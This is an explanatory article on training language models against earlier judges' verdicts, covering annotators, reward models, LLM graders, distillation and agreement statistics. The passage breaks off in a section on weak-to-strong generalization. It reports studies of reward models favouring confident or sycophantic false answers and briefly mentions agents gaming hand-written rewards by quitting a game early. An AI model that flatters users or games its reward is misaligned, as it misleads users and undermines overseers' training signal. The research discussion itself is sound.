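# Training AI to agree with earlier judges instead of with outcomes

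## What does it mean to train on agreement with earlier judges?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, answer questions well and decline harmful requests. This second stage, called post-training, requires a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. Sometimes the signal comes from an event, such as a program running or crashing. Often it comes from a judge, meaning any person or model whose verdict on an answer is recorded. Developers also use one judge's verdicts to train another judge, which scores well by agreeing with them.

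To see how this can go wrong, suppose researchers at an AI company write practice comparisons for the people they plan to hire. One item includes a short Python function that averages a list of numbers, and the question of whether it works on an empty list. The first answer is "Yes, it returns zero." The second is that the function probably fails, because it would divide by zero. The second answer is right, but the researcher responsible for the item likes the first one's confident tone and marks it as better.

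An applicant for a job as an annotator, someone who compares or rates answers for pay, now takes a test on these items. Choosing the confident false answer earns a point, and choosing the true one loses a point. Once hired, the annotator compares thousands of answers with the same preference for confidence. Next, the company fits a reward model, which reads an answer and predicts how much the annotators would like it. Its predictions improve as it gives higher scores to confident answers, including false ones. The company then trains the chatbot (called the policy) to get high scores from the reward model, so "Yes, it returns zero" brings more reward than the truth. Finally, a smaller student model learns to copy the policy's answers, and its training score improves as it comes to make the same false claim. Every stage rewards repeating the mistake, and none requires anyone to run the function,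 which would take a second.

The case is fictional, but experiments support individual links in the chain. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, hid that instruction from the crowdworkers who checked the answers, and compared the crowdworkers' marks with their own more careful ones. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when an answer sounded assertive. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias in reward models, which consistently scored an identical answer higher when it came with a higher stated confidence, whether the answer was good or bad. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that, on the hardest misconceptions it tested, a reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 ranked an answer that went along with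 the user's misconception above a helpful and truthful one 45% of the time. These studies used different models, and none of them followed one error from the researcher to the student, so they make the whole chain plausible but don't measure it.

### What each method compares with what

Ground truth is the fact a verdict is about, whether or not anyone has recorded it. In the invented case, the ground truth is that the function fails on an empty list. An outcome is an observation that gives evidence about the ground truth and does not depend on a judge's opinion, such as a biopsy result or the error message that appears when the function runs. Researchers often use "ground truth" more loosely, for whatever labels they have. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes a 2020 paper on summarisation that defines its "ground-truth task" as producing summaries that are as good as possible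 "according to our judgments".

This kind of training usually starts with annotators, who read a prompt and several candidate answers and compare the answers under written instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those comparisons to change the model. In Coyne's description, people rank answers, the developer combines the rankings where several people ranked the same answers, a reward model learns from the result, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

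The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, and on each pair the reward model pays a loss of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $r(x, y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, and $y_l$ is the other one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. Suppose a contractor preferred the false answer about the empty list. A reward model that puts the false answer two points ahead pays a loss of 0.13. One that puts the true answer two points ahead pays 2.13, and training pushes its scores the other way.

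Ouyang and colleagues report that such reward models had an accuracy of 72.4% on the contractors they had learned from and 69.6% on contractors whose labels they had never seen. "Accuracy" here means how often the reward model picked the same answer as a contractor. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The policy then maximises the reward model's score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. One version adds a term that preserves the policy's ability to predict ordinary text. Whether an answer is true can affect the objective only through the reward model's score.

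A model grader, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that scores answers in place of a person. For open-ended tasks, graders usually work from a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for each prompt. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training on rubrics as increasingly the default for such tasks. The grader checks an answer against the criteria, and the developer combines the results into a single reward. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that training depends strongly on the quality of the grader. Graders can also have reference labels that they are meant to match. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), these labels came from an existing dataset. The developers trained a small grader to copy a model four times its size, then used the small grader to reward the model being trained.

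Copying of this kind is distillation: a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, usually a larger or stronger model. In the classic form, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, the comparison is between two sets of probabilities for the next word. The student's loss at each position is

$$-\sum_z q(z)\log p(z)$$

where $q(z)$ is the teacher's probability for word $z$ and $p(z)$ is the student's. If the teacher gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, a student with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.33, and a student with the two reversed has a loss of 2.08. For the question about the empty list, "No" is the correct answer. Many developers skip the probabilities and simply train the student on text that the teacher wrote. There is also a variant with no second model. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, the teacher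 is the base model with the rubric in front of it and the student starts as the same model without the rubric, which removes the grader from training but does not bring in an outcome.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on checkable answers, can avoid this reliance on earlier judges. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the model receives a reward, often just pass or fail. For code, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the check may consist of unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. For mathematics, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) gives the example of comparing the model's final answer with a stored one. Running code produces an outcome, but a stored answer is only as reliable as the work that produced it.

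The word "verifiable" can mislead. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training a grader on verifiable rewards. For much of that training, the answer key is the median score that several leading models gave each answer. A program can verify that the grader matched the median, which is itself a judgment made by earlier judges.

| Training signal | Who or what supplies the answer key | Does an outcome ever enter? |
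|---|---|---|
| Entry test for annotators | Researchers | Only if the researchers checked their key against one |
| Fitting a reward model | Annotators | Only if the annotators ran the code or looked up the facts |
| Training a policy on a reward model | The reward model | No |
| Rubric reward | A model grader, working from a checklist | Only if a criterion calls for a real check, such as running code |
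| Distillation | The teacher | Only if the developer tests the teacher's answers and drops the failures |
| Match with a stored answer | Whoever worked out the answer | Yes, if a proof or calculation stands behind it |
| Unit tests | The author of the tests, plus the running program | Yes |

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict, and two judges can reach a high figure by luck. Suppose two annotators each mark 90 of 100 answers as good and 10 as bad, and give the same verdict on 86. Had they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "good" on about 81 answers ($0.9 \times 0.9$) and both "bad" on about one, so they would have agreed on 82 anyway. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, gives the usual correction, Cohen's kappa:

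$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agreed, and $P_e$ is the share on which luck alone would have made them agree. For the two annotators, $\kappa = (0.86 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.22$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. If each annotator had marked half the answers as good, only 50 agreements would be expected by chance, and the same 86 observed agreements would give a kappa of 0.72.

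The formula uses only the two annotators' verdicts, so when both mark the same false answer as good, their shared error raises $P_o$ exactly as a shared correct verdict would. (Agreement can be good evidence when judges make their mistakes independently.) Shared errors are the reason for the old distinction between reliability, how consistently judges give the same verdict on the same item, and validity, how well the verdicts track the thing they should measure. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from education. If a coding scheme equates engagement with raising hands, annotators can agree very well while all missing the pupil who is following quietly.

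Developers often approve a model grader based only on its agreement with earlier judges. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a typical and fairly careful example. On one of three scores, its grader reached a kappa of 0.77 with the combined labels of five experts, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. That is decent evidence that the grader can replace those five experts, but it can also repeat any mistakes they share without lowering its kappa.

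Who supplies the answer key also matters a great deal. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one grader's scores for 1,600 summaries with two panels' ratings of the same summaries. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. Both panels' combined ratings were reliable, so either panel would have passed a reliability check as an answer key.

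Even studies meant to test validity can end up measuring agreement. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three model graders and three people score analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. The graders agreed with each other on comprehensiveness at 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two judges, while the people agreed at only 0.09. Each grader's scores correlated weakly, at 0.16 to 0.33, with the people's average score, and the paper concludes that "reliability is not validity". These numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it is true. The average is itself a judgment, and on comprehensiveness it comes from three people who barely agreed. A weak correlation with it might mean that the graders were wrong or that the average was mostly noise.

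### Why developers use judges

In the invented case, the check was easy and skipping it was careless, but most requests to a chatbot can't be checked so easily. By the contractors' count, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used, and no unit test can tell whether a brainstorm is good. Other outcomes can be checked, but too late to use in training; whether a piece of health advice helped may take years to show. A developer could write a reward rule by hand, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that success is hard to define formally in many applications and that hand-written rules have a poor record. Its examples include agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

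Much of the move from human judges to model graders is due to cost. In *Lecture 7*, a course lecture on post-training, Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs $1 to more than $10, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but systematically biased.

Training on judges' verdicts also has large benefits. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as its predecessor GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks where answers should use only information from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People scored both tests, but on the second they could check claims against the text.

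Sometimes there is no fact beyond the judges' verdict for the AI to get right. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, annotators who supply evidence about some fact, and annotators who have a say because they represent the public. If a company wants answers in its house style, its researchers decide what that style is, so the AI only has to match their judgment. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged this, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". In its early work, Anthropic instead mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them for agreement.

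Problems arise when one label has to cover both kinds of question. OpenAI instructed contractors to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The researchers may well be the authority on what they find helpful, but they are just one more judge of the empty list question, and a single ranking doesn't separate these two kinds of judgment. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing and checking annotators differently for each.

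## When does agreement between judges show that they are right?

Developers want to know how often judges are right on questions with a right answer, such as whether a Python function works on an empty list, but in many cases they can measure only how often the judges agree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the judges are right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Two judges and a yes-or-no question

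Suppose Ada and Ben each label the same 100 claims as true or false. Half of the claims are true, and each judge is right 80% of the time on true and false claims alike. Their errors are independent given the ground truth, so among the true claims, Ben is no more likely to be wrong where Ada is wrong than where she is right, and the same holds among the false claims. Both are then right on 64 claims ($0.8 \times 0.8$) and both are wrong on 4 ($0.2 \times 0.2$). With only two labels, they also agree whenever both are wrong, so they agree on 68 claims in all. Chance alone would produce 50 agreements, so Cohen's kappa is $(0.68 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.36$.

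Of the 68 claims the two judges agree on, 64 (94%) have the right label. A developer who kept only the 68 would have much better labels than either judge could supply alone.

Now suppose that Ada and Ben learned the job from the same faulty answer key and make all the same errors. Each is still right 80% of the time. They agree on all 100 claims, so kappa is 1, but only 80% of their labels are right, the same as if Ada had judged alone. Two judges who are right only 60% of the time would also agree on everything if they made all the same errors.

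If the errors really are independent, a developer can work backwards from agreement to accuracy. Let $a$ be the agreement and $p$ the accuracy of each judge, assuming that both are equally accurate. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is a quadratic in $p$, and its larger solution is

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

With $a = 0.68$, the square root is 0.6, so $p$ is either 0.8 or 0.2. Both solutions fit because two judges who are independently wrong 80% of the time would also agree on 68% of claims. Choosing 0.8 means assuming that the judges are right more often than a coin toss would be. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If one answer in each pair really was better, and if the contractors were equally accurate and erred independently, each of them would be right about 84% of the time according to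 the formula.

Without independence, the formula fails. Let $e$ be each judge's error rate and $s$ the share of items that both get wrong. Each judge makes $e - s$ errors alone, and every one of those is a disagreement, so

$$a = 1 - 2(e - s)$$

That is one equation with two unknowns. Every pair of judges in this table agrees on 68% of items:

| Accuracy of each judge | Both right | Both wrong | Agreed labels that are right | Correlation between errors |
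|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 68% | 0% | 100% | −0.19 |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 94% | 0 |
| 60% | 44% | 24% | 65% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 34% | 34% | 50% | 0.36 |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found average correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.42 when pairs of language models judged false claims, so a correlation of 0.33 is not extreme.

Errors can also overlap when the judges have never met and had different teachers. Suppose everyone gets the easy half of the claims right, and on the hard half Ada and Ben are each right 60% of the time, independently. Each is then right on 80% of all the claims. They agree on all of the easy claims and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall, which gives an accuracy of 86% under the formula. Most real tests mix easy and hard items, so the formula will often overestimate the judges' accuracy.

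### What disagreement proves

Disagreement is easier to interpret. When two judges give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. When they share an error, both are. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates and $d$ is the share of items on which they disagree, then

$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2s$$

Since $s$ can't be negative, the average of the two error rates is at least $d/2$, with no assumption about independence. If an annotator and a researcher disagree on 30% of test items, their average error rate is at least 15%, though the count doesn't show which of them made the errors. (With more than two labels the floor still holds, because at least one of two disagreeing judges is wrong.)

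High agreement between two judges does not guarantee that their error rate is low. If they agree on 90% of items, their average error rate is at least 5%, but it can be as high as 95% if every label they agree on is wrong. This range widens as agreement rises, and at 100% agreement the error rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Smyth (1996), in *Bounds on the Mean Classification Error Rate of Multiple Experts*, considered larger groups, where the same argument applies. On a yes-or-no item, the group has made at least as many errors as there are judges in the minority. If five judges split four to one on every item, at least a fifth of their verdicts are wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* derives similar upper limits on annotators' average accuracy, without ground truth, to detect models that outperform them. It also derives a lower limit on the model's accuracy, which must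 rest on some further assumption because verdicts alone cannot rule out that everyone is making the same mistakes.

The two error rates alone don't settle how many errors the judges share; the developer also has to count their disagreements. Gorbett and colleagues consider two judges reviewing false claims, who wrongly accept shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of them. The share $s$ that both accept must satisfy

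$$\max(0,\ e_1 + e_2 - 1) \le s \le \min(e_1, e_2)$$

and its exact value depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their errors:

$$s = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

If one judge wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the weaker judge also makes every error the better judge makes, this rises to 5%. A developer who uses the weaker judge to check the better one would catch 90% of the better judge's mistakes in the first case and none in the second.

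A developer without ground truth can sometimes still prove that two judges share an error. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that it is larger. If both judges accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Suppose that, out of 100 such pairs, both judges accept the false claim in ten, and in six of those ten they also both accept the true claim. The developer can count those six and so knows that the judges share at least six errors. In the other four, at least one judge rejects the true claim, and a developer who doesn't know which claim is true can't distinguish this from agreement on the truth. The paper proves that no other statistic drawn from the verdicts can raise this guaranteed minimum without an assumption about which claims are true.

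### Scoring a judge against an imperfect key

The same difficulty affects any developer who scores a new judge against labels that contain mistakes. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the labels are right on 90% of items. On 100 items, a judge who is always right matches 90 labels and scores 90%. A judge who repeats all ten labeling mistakes and makes ten new ones on other items also scores 90%, but is right on only 80 items. The true accuracy of a judge who scores 90% could therefore be anything from 80% to 100%.

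If a judge's errors were unrelated to the key's, only a judge who was never wrong would be expected to score 90% against a key that is 90% right. In this example, then, assuming independent errors gives the highest possible estimate of the judge's accuracy rather than one in the middle. Formulas that correct a score for mistakes in the key need some assumption of this kind, but Resnick and colleagues think it is generally unsafe to assume that a classifier's errors are unrelated to people's.

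A worse judge can score higher against this key. A judge who scores 100% makes all ten of its mistakes and is right 90% of the time, while a perfect judge scores 90%. Training that rewards agreement with the key would push a perfect judge towards making those ten mistakes.

Adding people to the panel that writes the answer key helps only if they make different mistakes. If each person is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three is right 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, whatever the panel's size. Resnick and colleagues show that no finite panel can guarantee a classifier the same score that it would get against ground truth. A panel of three can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater ranks them correctly.

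They consider the hard case uncommon because it requires that an objective answer exists, that nobody has recorded it, and that a mistake does the same harm whether the item was obvious or borderline. That seems fair for content moderation, one of their main examples, but less convincing for a chatbot's factual claims. Whether a function fails on an empty list is an objective question, few developers have a recorded answer to every such question, and the program crashes whether the bug was obvious or subtle.

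### What a third judge adds

Two judges' verdicts provide too few numbers to work out the judges' error rates. Two yes-or-no verdicts on an item can form four patterns, and because the shares of the patterns add up to 100%, only three of the shares are independent. There are five unknowns: the share of items whose true answer is yes, and each judge's accuracy on the yes-items and on the no-items. Three judges produce eight patterns, which give seven independent shares for seven unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, a medical paper on misclassification, argues for using three observers.

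The classic method for estimating judges' error rates without an answer key comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed it for patient records, where nobody knows a patient's true response. It starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each judge's error rates against those guesses, revises the guesses by giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle, a process the paper calls "slow but sure". The method produces an error rate for every judge and a probability for every item's true label.

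It may seem odd that this is possible at all, but a simplified case shows how it works. Let each judge be equally accurate on yes-items and no-items, and let $c_i = 2p_i - 1$ measure how far judge $i$ beats guessing, so that 0 is a coin toss and 1 is perfection. If errors are independent, the agreement $a_{ij}$ between judges $i$ and $j$ satisfies $2a_{ij} - 1 = c_i c_j$. Three judges give three such equations, and solving them gives

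$$c_1^2 = \frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}$$

Suppose Ada, Ben and a third judge, Cal, are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Ada agrees with Ben on 74% of items and with Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal agree on 62%. The formula gives $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$ for Ada, so $c_1$ is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%, which matches the figure we started with.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) solves the full problem exactly for three judges, using only the counts of the eight possible patterns of yes and no answers. There are always two solutions, identical except that yes and no are swapped, so choosing between them requires assuming that the judges are mostly right. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that two judges are enough if the items fall into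 two groups with different shares of true yeses and each judge's error rates are the same in both groups.

All of these results assume that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Suppose Ben stops reading the items and copies Cal. Ben and Cal are now both right 70% of the time and agree on every item, while Ada agrees with each of them on 66% of items. The formula then estimates that Ben and Cal are right 100% of the time and Ada 66%, even though Ada is the most accurate of the three.

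A flawed answer key shared by all the annotators is more worrying for training on earlier judges than outright copying, which might be easy to spot. Suppose every annotator has learned the same flawed key and departs from it only through independent slips. Their verdicts are then independent given the key, so Dawid and Skene's method will fit the data very well, but the "accuracy" it estimates for each annotator will be accuracy at reproducing the key. No one could tell from the verdicts alone whether the key was flawed.

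Some kinds of dependence between judges can be detected. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues show that when three judges' errors are correlated, the equations almost always give an irrational number for the share of yes-items. The real share in a finite set of items must be a fraction, so an irrational result shows that the errors are correlated. They acknowledge that this has limited practical use, since real judges nearly always have slightly correlated errors. They also conjecture that if the equations give consistent answers for every group of three among four judges, the four judges' errors must be uncorrelated. The flawed key is a counterexample, because annotators who make independent mistakes in applying it can also pass this test.

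Statisticians have long worried about such dependence, and Torrance's thesis, *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (1994), examined its effects. Gorbett and colleagues studied language models and found that Dawid and Skene's method underestimated the shared error in most of their comparisons on film reviews.

The same assumption can make a method look better in tests than it would be in use. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues, 2016) scored annotators by how well the other annotators' labels predicted theirs, and treated unpredictable annotators as less trustworthy. On two medical datasets, the scores identified artificial annotators whose labels were true labels flipped at random. Random flips are independent errors, so this test favoured the method. Performance fell considerably only when a large proportion of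 the artificial annotators consistently flipped the right label and so shared their errors.

### Reliability as a limit on validity

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for test scores, contains a well-known result about reliability and validity. It splits an observed score $X$ into a stable part $T$ and random error $E$. The stable part is the average score over many imagined repetitions, so it includes any consistent bias. Reliability, $r$, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from $T$, or $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$. Validity here means the correlation between $X$ and the quantity $Y$ that the score should measure. Random error has no connection with $Y$, so

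$$\rho_{XY} = \rho_{TY}\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} \le \sqrt{r}$$

Scores with a reliability of 0.49 therefore can't correlate with the truth above 0.7.

Ada and Ben, each right 80% of the time, illustrate the limit. When their errors are independent, their verdicts correlate with each other at 0.36 and with the truth at 0.6, the square root of 0.36, so they are exactly as valid as the limit allows. When they share every error, they correlate with each other at 1 and the limit rises to 1, but the correlation with the truth stays at 0.6. (The judges in the earlier table who are right 84% of the time actually beat the limit, with a correlation of 0.68. They never make the same mistake, whereas the theory assumes unrelated errors when it uses agreement to estimate reliability.)

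The result shows that very unreliable scores can't be very valid, but a developer who raises agreement first can't assume that validity will follow. A change that raises reliability can also lower validity. For example, if observers counted raised hands instead of judging pupils' attention, they might agree more but measure attention less accurately.

The average of several judges' scores can be reliable even when the individual judges agree only weakly. If five judges' scores correlate with one another at 0.36, the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.74, which raises the limit on validity to 0.86. Averaging cancels errors that differ between judges but keeps the errors they share. This helps explain how both panels in Narayanan's study of summaries could give reliable ratings and still correlate so differently with the same grader.

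### Agreement between training runs

In one setting, agreement has predicted accuracy well even though errors overlap. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design, varying only random choices such as the order of the training examples. They then counted how often the two networks disagreed on new images, which requires no labels. If each network has an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the disagreement rate can lie anywhere between 0 and $2\varepsilon$, but in practice it was close to $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the average error was 33.5% and the average disagreement 30.2% when only the order differed. When the networks had different starting points and different training images, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%.

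Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. If a great many networks are trained in this way and vote on each image, the group is calibrated when any class that gets a share $q$ of the votes is correct a share $q$ of the time. Suppose there are two classes, and a share $q$ of the networks votes "cat" on each of a set of images. Two networks drawn at random disagree on such an image with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the group is calibrated, a share $q$ of these images are cats, and a random network errs on those with probability $1-q$. It errs on the remaining $1-q$ with probability $q$. Its error rate is therefore $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. This is true for every value of $q$, so the two rates are also equal over all the images.

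With two classes, the match implies that each network shares half of its errors with the other on average, because the average error rate is always $d/2 + s$. Under calibration, 80% agreement means 80% accuracy, whereas the formula for independent errors gives 89%.

If all the training runs pick up the same misconception, however, the group is not calibrated. The networks vote unanimously for a wrong label, so there are errors but no disagreement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that unless a developer already knows that calibration holds, checking it takes labelled data, which the method was meant to avoid needing. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason. They also show that the expected disagreement is the group's prediction of its error rate. That makes the theorem less surprising, because if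 a group of networks correctly predicts its own errors on average, its prediction will match its error rate.

Kirsch and Gal then tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on ordinary test images. Calibration was worse still on a test set that included pictures from another source. Test error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, so these results cast more doubt on calibration as the explanation than on the link between disagreement and error. Jiang and colleagues also found that disagreement often, but not always, still matched test error when the image style changed. One exception was a set of networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches.

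"Error" in these experiments means a mismatch with the dataset's labels. If two reward models are trained on the same annotators' labels, how often they disagree with each other might be a useful estimate of how often each departs from the annotators. But if the annotators prefer confident false answers, both models can agree with them and with each other, and the method will count those answers as correct.

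### When agreement carries no information

Take an item on which Ada has given a verdict. Ben's agreement multiplies the odds that Ada is right by

$$\frac{P(\text{Ben agrees} \mid \text{Ada is right})}{P(\text{Ben agrees} \mid \text{Ada is wrong})}$$

For the independent judges who are right 80% of the time, this ratio is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. It moves the odds from 4 to 1 up to 16 to 1, which is the 94% found earlier. If the ratio is 1, Ben's agreement is no evidence that Ada is right, however often the two agree. Agreement also loses its value as evidence of validity in some cases where the ratio isn't exactly 1. The main conditions to look for are these:

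- Ben takes the verdict from Ada instead of from the item. The copying doesn't have to be perfect. If Ben repeats 90% of Ada's verdicts regardless of whether they are right, the two agree on 90% of items and the ratio is still exactly 1.
- Ada and Ben both rely on the same answer key, rule or textbook. Their agreement can expose careless departures from it, but it would be just as high if the key were wrong.
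- Both respond to the same feature of an answer, such as a confident tone, and that feature is no more common in right answers than in wrong ones.
- Someone has already selected for agreement, by dismissing annotators who departed from the key or deleting items on which the judges split. High agreement among the remaining verdicts is then a product of the selection.
- Both judges give nearly every item the same label. Two judges who approve everything agree completely without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this, but not for the other conditions.

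The ratio can also fall below 1, even when the judges work independently. Suppose the question about the empty list fools most people, so Ada and Ben each have a 20% chance of getting it right. Ben agrees with Ada 20% of the time if she is right and 80% of the time if she is wrong. His agreement therefore lowers the chance that Ada is right from 20% to about 6%.

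## Can a learner trained on a judge's verdicts become better than the judge?

A learner can become more accurate than the judge whose verdicts it learned from. The size of the improvement depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### Noise and bias

Some of a judge's errors are noise, such as slips from tiredness, which follow no pattern in the items. Others are bias, meaning the judge tends to make the same error whenever an item has a particular feature.

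Suppose Ada labels 100 Python functions by whether they work on an empty list. Forty add up the numbers in a list, and these work. Another 40 return the largest number, and these fail. The last 20 return the average, and these fail too, but Ada believes they return zero. She also writes down the opposite of what she believes one time in five, at random. A learner that can tell the three kinds of function apart learns to give each kind the label Ada gives it most often.

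| Kind of function | Number | Truth | Ada's correct labels | Learner's correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 40 | Works | 32 | 40 |
| Largest | 40 | Fails | 32 | 40 |
| Average | 20 | Fails | 4 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | 68 | 80 |

The learner beats Ada by 12 points without ever seeing a true answer. It does worse than she does on questions about averages, because her slips there sometimes produced the right label by accident. More labels from Ada wouldn't help, since they would only reinforce the misconception the learner picked up from her.

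Scoring learners by their agreement with Ada favours those that share her misconception, as any flawed answer key would. This learner agrees with her on 80 of the 100 functions, while a learner that was always right would agree with her on only 68.

A learner can average out the slips only if it has several labels for items it treats as alike, just as a majority vote requires several judges. With 25 labels for one kind of function, the most common label matches Ada's belief more than 99.9% of the time. A model that memorised each function's label separately would also reproduce the slips.

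For numerical scores, the stable part of Ada's score in classical test theory is the truth about item $x$ plus her bias, $b(x)$. If her noise has variance $\sigma^2$, her mean squared error is $\sigma^2$ plus the average of $b(x)^2$. A learner that has worked out her average score for every kind of item removes the $\sigma^2$ term but keeps the error from her bias.

### Models of clinicians

Psychologists have tested this idea on human judges. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the work of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. The clinicians saw only the patients' profiles on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of 11 MMPI scores to match that clinician's ratings as closely as possible,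 without using the diagnoses.

The typical clinician's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical model of a clinician at 0.31. A weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46. That last figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the same profiles used to set the weights, but with 861 profiles and 11 weights, the usual correction lowers it only to 0.45. For 86% of the clinicians, the model was more accurate than the clinician it was based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

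Goldberg also gives an equation that shows how much of the remaining gap is bias. The validity of a clinician's model is

$$r_m = G \times R_e$$

where $R_e$ is the 0.46 that the best weighted sum achieves and $G$ is the correlation between the clinician's weighted sum and the best one. For the typical clinician $G$ was 0.68, and $0.68 \times 0.46 = 0.31$. The model is perfectly consistent, so the whole shortfall from 0.46 comes from giving the wrong weights to the scales. Consistency itself added about 0.07 to the clinician's validity, but the model lost almost 0.05 of that because the clinicians had noticed something useful that a weighted sum can't express.

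Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians gave a correlation of 0.35, which was better than modelling one of them. A model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because there was little noise left to remove. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about which information matters, a model of their decisions will repeat it.

I would put more weight on the gap between 0.31 and 0.46 than on the one between 0.28 and 0.31.

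The diagnoses were themselves verdicts by hospital staff. Goldberg marks only three of the seven patient samples as "uncontaminated", which normally means that whoever made the diagnosis had not seen the test. The typical model beat the typical clinician in two of those samples and lost in the third.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started the current work on this question in language models. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, so the OpenAI team let a small model stand in for the people. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. The score is the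 "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

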